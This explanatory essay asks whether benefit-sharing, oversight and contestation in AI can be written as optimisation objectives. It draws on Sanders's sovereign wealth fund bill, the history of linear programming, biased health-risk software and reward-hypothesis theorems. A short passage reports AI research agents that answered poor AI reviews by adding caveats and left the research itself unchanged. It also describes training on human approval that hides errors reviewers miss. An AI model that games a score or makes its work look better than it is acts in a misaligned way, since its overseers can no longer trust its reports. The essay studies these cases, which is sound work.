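# Can questions of benefit-sharing, oversight and contestation be written as optimisation objectives?

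## The three questions and what it means to write them as an objective

Optimisation is the search for the best option according to a stated measure. Linear programming, an early form of it, became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the Soviet Union and the United States were trying to plan wood production and air force deployments on limited budgets. Companies now use optimisation to route trucks and choose investments. Most machine learning uses it too. To train a model, engineers choose a score for its errors, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that score as low as possible.

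Artificial intelligence also raises questions that few people would at first see as optimisation problems: who gets the money, who can stop a system or company that is doing harm, and what a person can do about a wrong decision. Some researchers have tried to write these questions as optimisation problems, and others think that doing so misunderstands them.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

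Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the standard form of an optimisation problem as "minimise f(x), subject to a list of conditions on x". Here x is the *decision variable*, which is what someone gets to choose, and it may be one number or thousands. The function f is the *objective*, which gives every choice a score. Each condition is a *constraint*, which every acceptable choice must meet whatever its score. The choices that meet all the constraints make up the *feasible set*. Some problems maximise f instead, which makes no important difference.

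No straight line passes through all three of the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), so summarising them with a line means choosing the one that fits best. A line has the form y = mx + b, and the decision variables are the slope m and the intercept b. The usual objective, least squares, is to minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. With no constraints, the feasible set contains every possible pair of values for m and b. The best line is y = 0.5x + 0.67, with a total squared error of about 0.17.

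If zero input must mean zero output, the line has to pass through the origin. This constraint shrinks the feasible set to lines of the form y = mx. The best of these is y = 0.79x, and its error is 0.36, roughly double the error without the constraint. A constraint can only remove options, so it can never improve the best available score.

We could instead leave out the constraint and change the objective, adding up the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. The best line is then y = 0.5x + 0.5. The points and the freedom to choose a line are the same, but the answer changes because squaring penalises one large miss more heavily than several small ones with the same total. Whether large misses should count for more depends on what the line is for. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) also use line-fitting as an example in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, and point out that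 people sometimes pick an error measure simply because it is easy to compute with.

Writing a problem as an optimisation objective leaves out a good deal before any calculation starts. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, a delivery firm looking for efficient routes assumes that its trucks always get the same number of miles per gallon, so it doesn't have to measure speed, traffic lights and fuel grade. That simplification is fairly harmless. Reducing a regulatory fine to a single dollar amount, another of their examples, is less so, because it omits the bureaucracy that investigates and deliberates before imposing a real fine. Optimisation also starts with a decision-maker who has a set of options, which leaves out the question of whether that person should be making the decision.

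Whether a value is written as the objective or as a constraint also matters. Suppose a city wants decent transport in its poorer neighbourhoods. It can hire private firms, which maximise profit subject to a minimum level of service there, or it can run a public agency, which maximises access subject to a budget. Both problems include access and money, but a firm that maximises profit has no reason to exceed the minimum, so its optimal plan will tend to provide exactly that level of service.

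### Three questions about AI

Researchers who study AI in society often call it *socio-technical*. The term goes back to Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery, who studied English coal miners in the era of the Second World War. *The Missing Variable* (2025) uses it for systems whose social and technical parts depend on each other, including hardware, software, operators, organisations, work processes and the surrounding environment. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the glossary of the International AI Safety Report for defining a "system" as models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user. Anyone who uses this definition will tend to look for fixes within the models and components, and will overlook training requirements, protocols and outright bans.

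Three socio-technical questions are at issue here:

1. Benefit-sharing: who gets the gains from AI?
2. Oversight: who controls AI, and can they correct it or stop it?
3. Contestation: how can people challenge a decision that affects them, or the rule behind it, with a real chance of changing it?

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, raised the questions of benefit-sharing and oversight, but not contestation. According to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, he asked who would own and control the future that AI brings, who would benefit from it and who would suffer. On 18 June he turned these questions into a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825 in the US Senate. The bill is a good running example because it tries to settle benefit-sharing and oversight with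 one instrument.

### The Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The bill is still a proposal. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists that as the last action. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to pass under the Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and someone would have to reintroduce it.

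Under the bill text, any company with more than $200 million in yearly gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics would owe a tax of 50 per cent of its equity, payable only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and hand them to the Treasury, which would then own half. The main levy is a one-time tax, as Sanders describes it, but the bill would also tax any shares the company issued later, to keep the public's stake at half.

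The shares would go into a fund. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts its worth at $7 trillion on current valuations, and says that a 5 per cent annual dividend could start at more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic holds up: 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which comes to about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) has the payment coming every month. It would come once a year.)

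Neither the $7 trillion nor the $1,000 appears in the bill, which specifies 5 per cent of the fund's average month-end market value, less running costs. Congress would divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing, so the payment would reach $1,000 only if all of the money went out as cash and valuations held. Reason argues that the bill would probably depress valuations, because a new owner with other priorities would take half of the companies' equity. That seems right both to investors who follow the crowd and to sceptics. If valuations fell by 30 per cent, the payment would drop to about $720.

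The bill addresses the oversight question by creating an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could come from one party. The commission would vote all the fund's shares and put its own representatives on company boards. Sanders's office says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the American people. Half the votes is enough to block a motion that needs a majority, but not to pass one alone.

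The bill makes little provision for contestation. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter, but the bill sets up no procedure of its own for a worker, or someone who lives beside a data centre, to challenge a vote. It also shields board representatives from legal challenge for advancing the commission's goals.

### A dividend and a commission

The dividend looks like something to optimise. If V is the fund's value, N the number of people and r the share of the fund paid out each year, the payment per person is rV/N. Maximising that payment for a single year means setting r at 100 per cent, which gives everyone about $20,600 once and empties the fund. A sensible planner therefore adds the constraint that the fund must not shrink. If its assets grow by a fraction g each year, r can be no larger than g, and the best choice is r = g. With growth of 5 per cent, the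 5 per cent in the bill is the optimum.

People can still disagree about whether everyone should get the same amount or poorer people should get more. Economists address this question with a social welfare function, which turns the well-being of many people into one score for the group. Shares in private companies have no market price, so the Treasury would have to estimate one, and people could dispute the estimate. These disagreements are about which function to write down and what numbers to put into it.

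The commission is harder to picture as an objective. The bill directs it to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but gives these goals no weights. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre that would create jobs and burn a lot of gas. A planner could score the project on each goal and add up the weighted scores, but someone would have to choose the weights, and the bill leaves that judgement to the commissioners, vote by vote. Much of the point of having a commission is who does the weighing, and a score for data centres doesn't include that.

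The dividend and the commission could also work against each other. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* notes that the bill would tie taxpayers to the success of companies that build unpopular data centres and displace workers. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that such a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The worry extends beyond Sanders's plan. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank, compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Sanders, by contrast, thinks owning half the shares would make the companies easier to regulate.

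Who is right depends partly on what the commissioners try to achieve. If they tried to maximise the dividend, they would have a reason to vote against any safety delay that lowered the share price. The bill gives them five goals, which include financial solvency but not high returns.

### Three meanings of "can be written as an objective"

Someone who claims that benefit-sharing or oversight "can be written as an objective" may mean any of three things. The labels used for them here are not standard terms in the field.

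A question is *representable* if some function exists that ranks the options correctly. It is *specifiable* if someone can write that function down beforehand in measurable quantities. A function is *authoritative* if optimising it settles the question for those bound by the result.

A single choice from a short list is easy to write as the solution to an optimisation problem. Laufer and colleagues observe that any decision can be written this way if the modeller narrows the feasible set enough and frames the objective in the right way. They add that swapping "minimise" for "maximise" makes the worst plan optimal. Calling a decision "optimal" therefore does not justify it until we know what the objective was and why anyone should care about it.

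The commission shows how far apart the three meanings can be. Suppose it exists and always votes rightly. A function that gives a score of 1 to whatever the commissioners would choose and 0 to everything else then represents its job perfectly. Maximising this function would always produce the right vote, but the function is useless because nobody can fill in the scores until the commissioners have voted.

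Suppose a forecaster learns to predict the commissioners' votes from company filings and their published records, and never makes a mistake. The function is then specifiable as well as representable. A Treasury official could vote the shares according to the forecast without consulting the commissioners. Every vote would be the same, but the official would have no right to cast any of them, because the bill gives the votes to seven people whom the Senate has confirmed and whom the President can remove for neglect of duty. A company on the losing side could fairly object that nobody entitled to decide had decided. A defender of optimisation might reply that the function should also give points for who casts the vote. There is serious dispute over whether that solves the problem or concedes the objection.

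Sometimes a plain number does have authority. At an ordinary auction, the highest bid wins. The auctioneer announces this rule in advance and the bidders accept it by taking part, so the result binds them even if the winner is not the person who would most enjoy the painting or who most deserves it. The three meanings are therefore not successive levels, because whether a function binds people does not depend on how well it ranks the options.

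People who do not separate these meanings can easily talk past each other. An engineer might show that a rule for sharing benefits fits into a training objective, and a resident might reply that nobody asked her. The engineer has shown that the rule is representable, and perhaps specifiable, while the resident is objecting to how it was chosen.

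## Why machine learning turns problems into one number to optimise

An engineer who writes a benefit-sharing rule as a training objective is following the usual practice in machine learning. This is partly because the standard way of training a model only works on a single score. It is also because, historically, military planners and research funders each had their own uses for a single number.

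### Average loss and gradient descent

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. The line y = mx has one parameter, the slope m, and a large language model has billions. To train a model, an engineer needs examples with known answers and a penalty for getting an answer wrong. The usual score is the average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and n is the number of examples. For the i-th example, xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is the right answer and f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's answer. The loss ℓ measures how far apart the two answers are, and Σ means adding up the losses over all the examples. Each setting of the parameters therefore gets one number, and lower is better.

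The engineer also needs to know which way to change the parameters. If L changes smoothly as the parameters change, calculus gives its slope with respect to each one, and the list of these slopes is called the gradient. *Gradient descent* changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

The earlier example of fitting a line through the origin to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) shows this. With squared error, the average loss is (14m² − 22m + 9)/3, and the slope of the loss is (28m − 22)/3. At m = 0 the loss is 3 and its slope is −7.33, so raising m reduces it. With a step size of 0.1, we subtract 0.1 times the slope from m, which moves m to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.13. The slope there is only −0.49, so the next step is much shorter and moves m to 0.78, close to the best value of 0.79.

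The method depends on having one score. At m = 0.8 the line is too low at the first point and too high at the third. Someone who cared only about the first point would raise m, while someone who cared only about the third would lower it. The average settles the disagreement by weighting all the points equally. Engineers with several aims, such as accuracy and politeness, usually add up the weighted scores before taking a step. Some methods keep the scores separate and return a range of compromises, but someone has to choose one.

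A single score also takes less compute to optimise than several. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the loss to find how a small change in each parameter would affect it. This takes roughly as much compute as a few evaluations of the loss, though the amount grows with the number of separate scores. Testing a billion parameters one at a time would take a billion evaluations for every step.

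The need for a smooth score means engineers often train a model on something other than what they care about. When a model labels photographs, for example, a tiny change to one parameter usually changes no labels, so the number of mistakes has a slope of zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter. Engineers train instead on a penalty that grows as the model gives the right label a lower probability, and count the mistakes afterwards. Reinforcement learning can use a score that isn't smooth, such as the result of a game, because it tries many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, but it still needs one number for each attempt.

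### Dantzig's objective function

Planners did not always start from an objective. In 1946, when George Dantzig was mathematical adviser to the US Air Force Comptroller, colleagues challenged him to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalled that his first model had no objective function, because practical planners had no way to use one. He gave the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, which can be done in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways. A computer checking a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered only a tiny fraction. Planners therefore relied on ground rules from people in authority, which ruled out most of the options before anyone compared them.

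In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective, and that summer he proposed the simplex method, which finds the best plan without checking every plan. By 1981 a computer could solve the 70-job problem in about a second. Two decades later, in *Linear Programming*, Dantzig attributed the earlier lack of interest in optimisation mainly to the fact that nobody could compute the answers. According to a 2024 memoir from the National Academy of Sciences, it would be a mistake to credit him with the concept of an objective function. Writing one down became useful in 1947, when there was a practical way to optimise it.

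Dantzig thought the old system led people to confuse means with ends. He wrote that a Navy man, asked how to win the war, would say battleships, and an Air Force general would say bombers. This is a good argument for stating the goal first, but the simplex method can't take "win the war" as an objective. The planner has to supply a number such as cost or tonnes delivered, and can then mistake that number for the goal, as the general did with bombers.

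### The Common Task Framework

Machine learning began reducing problems to a single number partly because a funder wanted to know what its money was achieving. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research had strong support from the US military's research agency, DARPA, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) cites this as an example of how badly early AI researchers overpromised. After years of disappointment and funding cuts, DARPA's staff had to work out whether the field was making any progress.

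In the late 1980s, researchers adopted the *Common Task Framework*, in which they worked on a concrete problem with public data and evaluators scored their systems on unseen data. A modern benchmark has the same parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation examples, a metric and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for instance, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits, and current methods get about 99.87 per cent right. Like the training loss, the score is usually an average over examples, but it is calculated on examples that the model did not train on.

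Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the recipe as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. Under what he calls the field's "iron rule", researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. The approach has spread to other sciences. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in a Nobel Prize for protein structure prediction models that had far outscored earlier methods on a long-running benchmark challenge. The iron rule also gives researchers a strong reason to pick problems that already have a score.

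### How a vague goal becomes a target variable

The *target variable* is the quantity that a model learns to predict, yᵢ in the average-loss formula. A benchmark comes with this variable already chosen, but in a company or a hospital somebody has to choose it.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one team did this. One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers leads, meaning the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager wanted to improve the leads' "quality" so that dealers would keep buying them.

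Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers shared their financing decisions with CarCorp, so the data scientists had too little training data. The team turned to credit scores instead. It had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped between suppliers. Market analysis suggested that people scoring above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team tried to predict who scored above 500. For people with scores near 500, the best models did slightly better than chance. The company decided not to buy more data, and two months later it halted the project.

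By then "quality" had come to mean a credit score above 500, and the change affected people looking for loans. Under the matching version, almost everyone had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to accept them. Under the credit-score version, people below 500 might never reach any dealer. Passi and Barocas don't think matching was clearly fairer, since it would have copied the dealers' existing biases. Nobody on the team explicitly debated the ethics of either version. The choice depended on the available data, the cost of more data and the accuracy of the models.

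CarCorp seems to be fairly typical. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. When choosing a target, the data scientists weighed whether it measured the right concept, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it needed and whether it would work elsewhere. They were flexible about whether it measured the right concept, but several had hard cut-offs for how well a model could predict it. One used an AU-ROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead. (AU-ROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.) These priorities are odd, because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists are stricter about accuracy because it is easy to reduce to one number.

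One participant built a tool that scored school essays from one to six. His team tried predicting several outcomes to better capture good writing, but returned to one because the complicated version was a hassle to maintain. When the team adopted the most common accuracy measure in the field, the more accurate model never gave a six, and some students rewrote their essays as many as 60 times trying to get one.

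### Predicting cost in place of need

The most thoroughly documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. Software of this type scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access to the software's inputs, predictions and objective, and to the patients' later health records, which is unusual for outside researchers.

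The programme is meant for the patients who would gain most from it. They are hard to identify, because that means predicting each patient's future with and without the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, so they use need as a proxy for benefit. The software's maker then used the patient's medical costs in the following year, which appear in insurance claims, as a proxy for need.

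Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The software predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so the software scored them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including transport, the demands of work and child care, lower trust in the health system and the way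 doctors treat Black patients. When they simulated closing the gap in health by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
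|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, and a hospital could have defended any of those targets. Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2 per cent. Having doctors review the scores is therefore a weak safeguard when the target is wrong.

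The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Both sides of the argument about optimisation can cite this case. Cost was easy to specify but ranked patients wrongly, as critics would expect. However, the remedy was to choose a better target, not to stop using one. Researchers needed tens of thousands of records to find the fault, which a patient who missed out could not have seen in her own score.

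### Tasks with a checkable score

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do much of this optimising. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. The researchers then tested agents on work without a fixed score. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of credit for each question, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results as conference submissions.

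The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers, which gave them a rough score. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

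Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Labs have released stronger models since, though a second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence that today's agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other critical parts.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* why the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks matters. They examine the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They call a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks can still be supervised well. Nobody can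 write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so their labels are good enough to train on. Problems arise with *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a set of safety tests shows that a new model is safe.

Training on human approval then makes work look better than it is. Suppose reviewers notice nine in ten arithmetic errors but only one in ten bad assumptions. Training will remove most of the arithmetic errors and leave most of the bad assumptions, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. This is related to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise it. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, though they think neither is ready. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over,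 or break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

Questions about sharing the gains from AI look fuzzy in this sense, and may be harder still, because some may have no answer that everyone would have to accept, however good the reviewers. One example is whether a worker who loses her job to AI should get a larger dividend than her neighbour. By contrast, whether a model is safe has an answer, even if the reviewers get it wrong.

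### What a narrow formulation is good for

People who favour narrow formulations can point out that the alternative is often worse. Before 1947, Air Force planners had only their leaders' "experience" and "mature judgment" (the quotation marks are Dantzig's). DARPA's staff could not tell good research from confidently presented research until they had a common test. A hospital that chose patients on doctors' hunches might have been just as unfair to Black patients, and the unfairness would have been much harder to prove without recorded scores and a stated target. Hardt seems right to argue, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

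A benchmark score supports only limited conclusions, though. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the conditions under which it is evidence of future performance: the test data should be independent of the model, come from the same population as the future cases, and be large enough. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Even then, the result applies only to the problem the benchmark poses, and a broader claim needs a separate argument. The health-risk software would have passed such a test, because it predicted costs accurately for both groups.

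In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, the writer Phil Tinline worries about people who conclude that anything without a measure is not worth bothering with. His examples of things that matter but are hard to count include kindness, social peace and the concentration of power. He doesn't want to abandon optimisation, though. He notes that Dantzig was a planner for the state, and that a government could set strict limits on inequality and optimise within them. Similarly, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, in his 2026 book *The Irrational Decision*, credits mathematical decision-making with successes in speeding up computers, regulating drugs and running online commerce, but thinks it fails on messy human problems.

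Dantzig met an early version of this objection when he first presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians. The statistician Harold Hotelling said that everyone knew the world was non-linear. The mathematician John von Neumann answered on Dantzig's behalf that the speaker had stated his axioms, and that people should use the method only where the axioms held. Dantzig later conceded that the world is non-linear, but added that linear inequalities approximate most of what comes up in practical planning.

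A supply planner can find out whether the approximation was good enough by checking whether the trucks arrive. A member of Sanders's proposed commission who votes for a data centre can count the jobs and measure the pollution afterwards, but she can't tell from those figures whether she gave jobs and pollution the right weights.

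## Which goals a single number can represent

A commissioner might choose the wrong weights for jobs and pollution. A more basic worry is that no weights would be right because her goals don't fit into a single score. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this problem closely. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step it takes. It learns to collect as much reward as it can, usually counting later rewards for a little less than earlier ones.

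In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this set-up is general enough for any goal. Under his *reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". (A scalar is a single number, and an expected value is an average weighted by probability.) *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, made a stronger claim. It suggested that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence, including language and social skills. Someone could reject that theory of intelligence and still accept the reward hypothesis, which is only the claim that every goal is, in the terms used here, representable.

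### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann, who later defended Dantzig's axioms, worked out with the economist Oskar Morgenstern when a number can stand in for someone's preferences. Their theorem is about *lotteries*, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a planner ranks every lottery over some set of outcomes. Her ranking may satisfy four axioms:

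1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or finds them equally good. For instance, she can compare a $1,000 dividend with a right to appeal against automated decisions.
2. *Transitivity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If she ranks equal dividends above dividends for the poor alone, and those above no dividends, she ranks equal dividends above none.
3. *Independence.* Mixing the same third option into both sides, with the same probability, doesn't change her preference. If she prefers human appeal panels to automated ones, she also prefers a coin toss between human panels and no appeals to a coin toss between automated panels and no appeals.
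4. *Continuity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If she ranks a large dividend above a small one, and a small one above losing control of an AI system, there is some chance of losing control at which gambling on the large dividend is exactly as good as taking the small one.

There is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the planner does if and only if her ranking satisfies all four axioms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains the construction, which assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Suppose these outcomes are dividends of $1,000 and nothing, and the planner finds a certain $700 exactly as good as an 85 per cent chance of $1,000. Then $700 has a utility of 0.85. A coin toss between $1,000 and $700 has an expected utility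 of 0.925, so she must prefer it to a 90 per cent chance of $1,000, which has an expected utility of 0.9.

The 1 and the 0 on a utility scale are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the ranking. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise keeps their order. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) concludes that a utility or a reward has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

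Each axiom is open to challenge. Completeness fails if some values share no common scale. The usual challenge to independence is the Allais paradox. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence rules out making both choices. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that anyone who writes down a reward function is forcing the goal to obey the axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

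### From whole outcomes to step-by-step rewards

The theorem gives a score to a complete outcome, while a reinforcement-learning agent gets its rewards one step at a time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what else has to be true for the step-by-step version to work. They treat an outcome as a *history*, the full sequence of what the agent has observed and done. If preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). The reward for taking step t after history h can then simply be the change in utility:

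r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with the step t added at the end. If an agency's history has a utility of 0 at the start, 2 after its first decision and 5 after its second, the rewards are the increases, 2 and 3. They add up to 5, the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate utilities always cancel. In this weak sense, the four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true.

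The reward for a step depends on everything that came before it, so whoever hands out the rewards must remember the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that a real agent or observer may not be able to compute such rewards. With only the four axioms, each history gets its own number, which need not be related to any other. If there are ten possible steps at each of 20 points, there are 10²⁰ histories to score.

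Engineers therefore normally use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues show that this takes a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. Under the axiom, the gap in utility between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

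When γ(t) is 1, an agent with an equal chance of living through A or B doesn't mind whether the extra step is added to A or B, even if it likes A far more.

If we let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone, the axiom becomes:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the ordinary sum of discounted rewards, and each reward now depends on one step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies all five axioms. Their theorem therefore identifies the goals for which Sutton's hypothesis is true, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis as a whole.

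### Treating two regions alike

Some ordinary goals fail the fifth axiom. Suppose an agency must choose how people appeal against automated benefit decisions, first in the North and then in the South. Each region can have a human panel or a software reviewer. Officials would accept either, as long as both regions get the same one.

Let the reward be *a* for a human panel in the North, *b* for software in the North, *c* for a human panel in the South and *d* for software in the South.

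| North | South | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | a + c | Yes |
| Software | Software | b + d | Yes |
| Human | Software | a + d | No |
| Software | Human | b + c | No |

The scores of the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones. With a = 3, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 0, for example, human panels everywhere scores 5, software everywhere scores 1 and each mixed plan scores 3. If we make the two acceptable plans tie for first place, the other two tie with them. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

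The argument adapts one from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which the acceptable plans are those that choose different actions in the two places. The paper also gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The regions example breaks the fifth axiom because the North's decision reverses which decision is better in the South, and the factor γ(t) can shrink a preference but can't reverse it.

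Abel and colleagues also tested how common it is for a goal to have no Markov reward that expresses it. They drew random sets of acceptable plans in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward could pick out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable plans became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the goals people have, but treating like cases alike, which a Markov reward can fail to express, is a common demand on public agencies.

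Sharing benefits can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent can give a dollar to one of two people at each step, and its goal is to make the poorer one as well off as possible. The best choice depends on who has received less so far, which a reward based only on the latest step can't reflect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that several rewards can be merged into one Markov reward only as a weighted sum, so a Markov reward can't rank plans by how well off the worst-off person is, except in trivial cases.

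The regions problem is easily fixed by adding the North's system to the description of the South's decision, then giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Another fix is to keep two scores. The first is +1 for a human panel in the North and −1 for one in the South, and the second is its negative. The acceptable plans are then exactly those where neither total falls below zero. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that some set of per-step scores can always pick out the acceptable plans, provided the plans don't involve chance, though someone still has to work out which scores to keep.

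### When no profit justifies any risk

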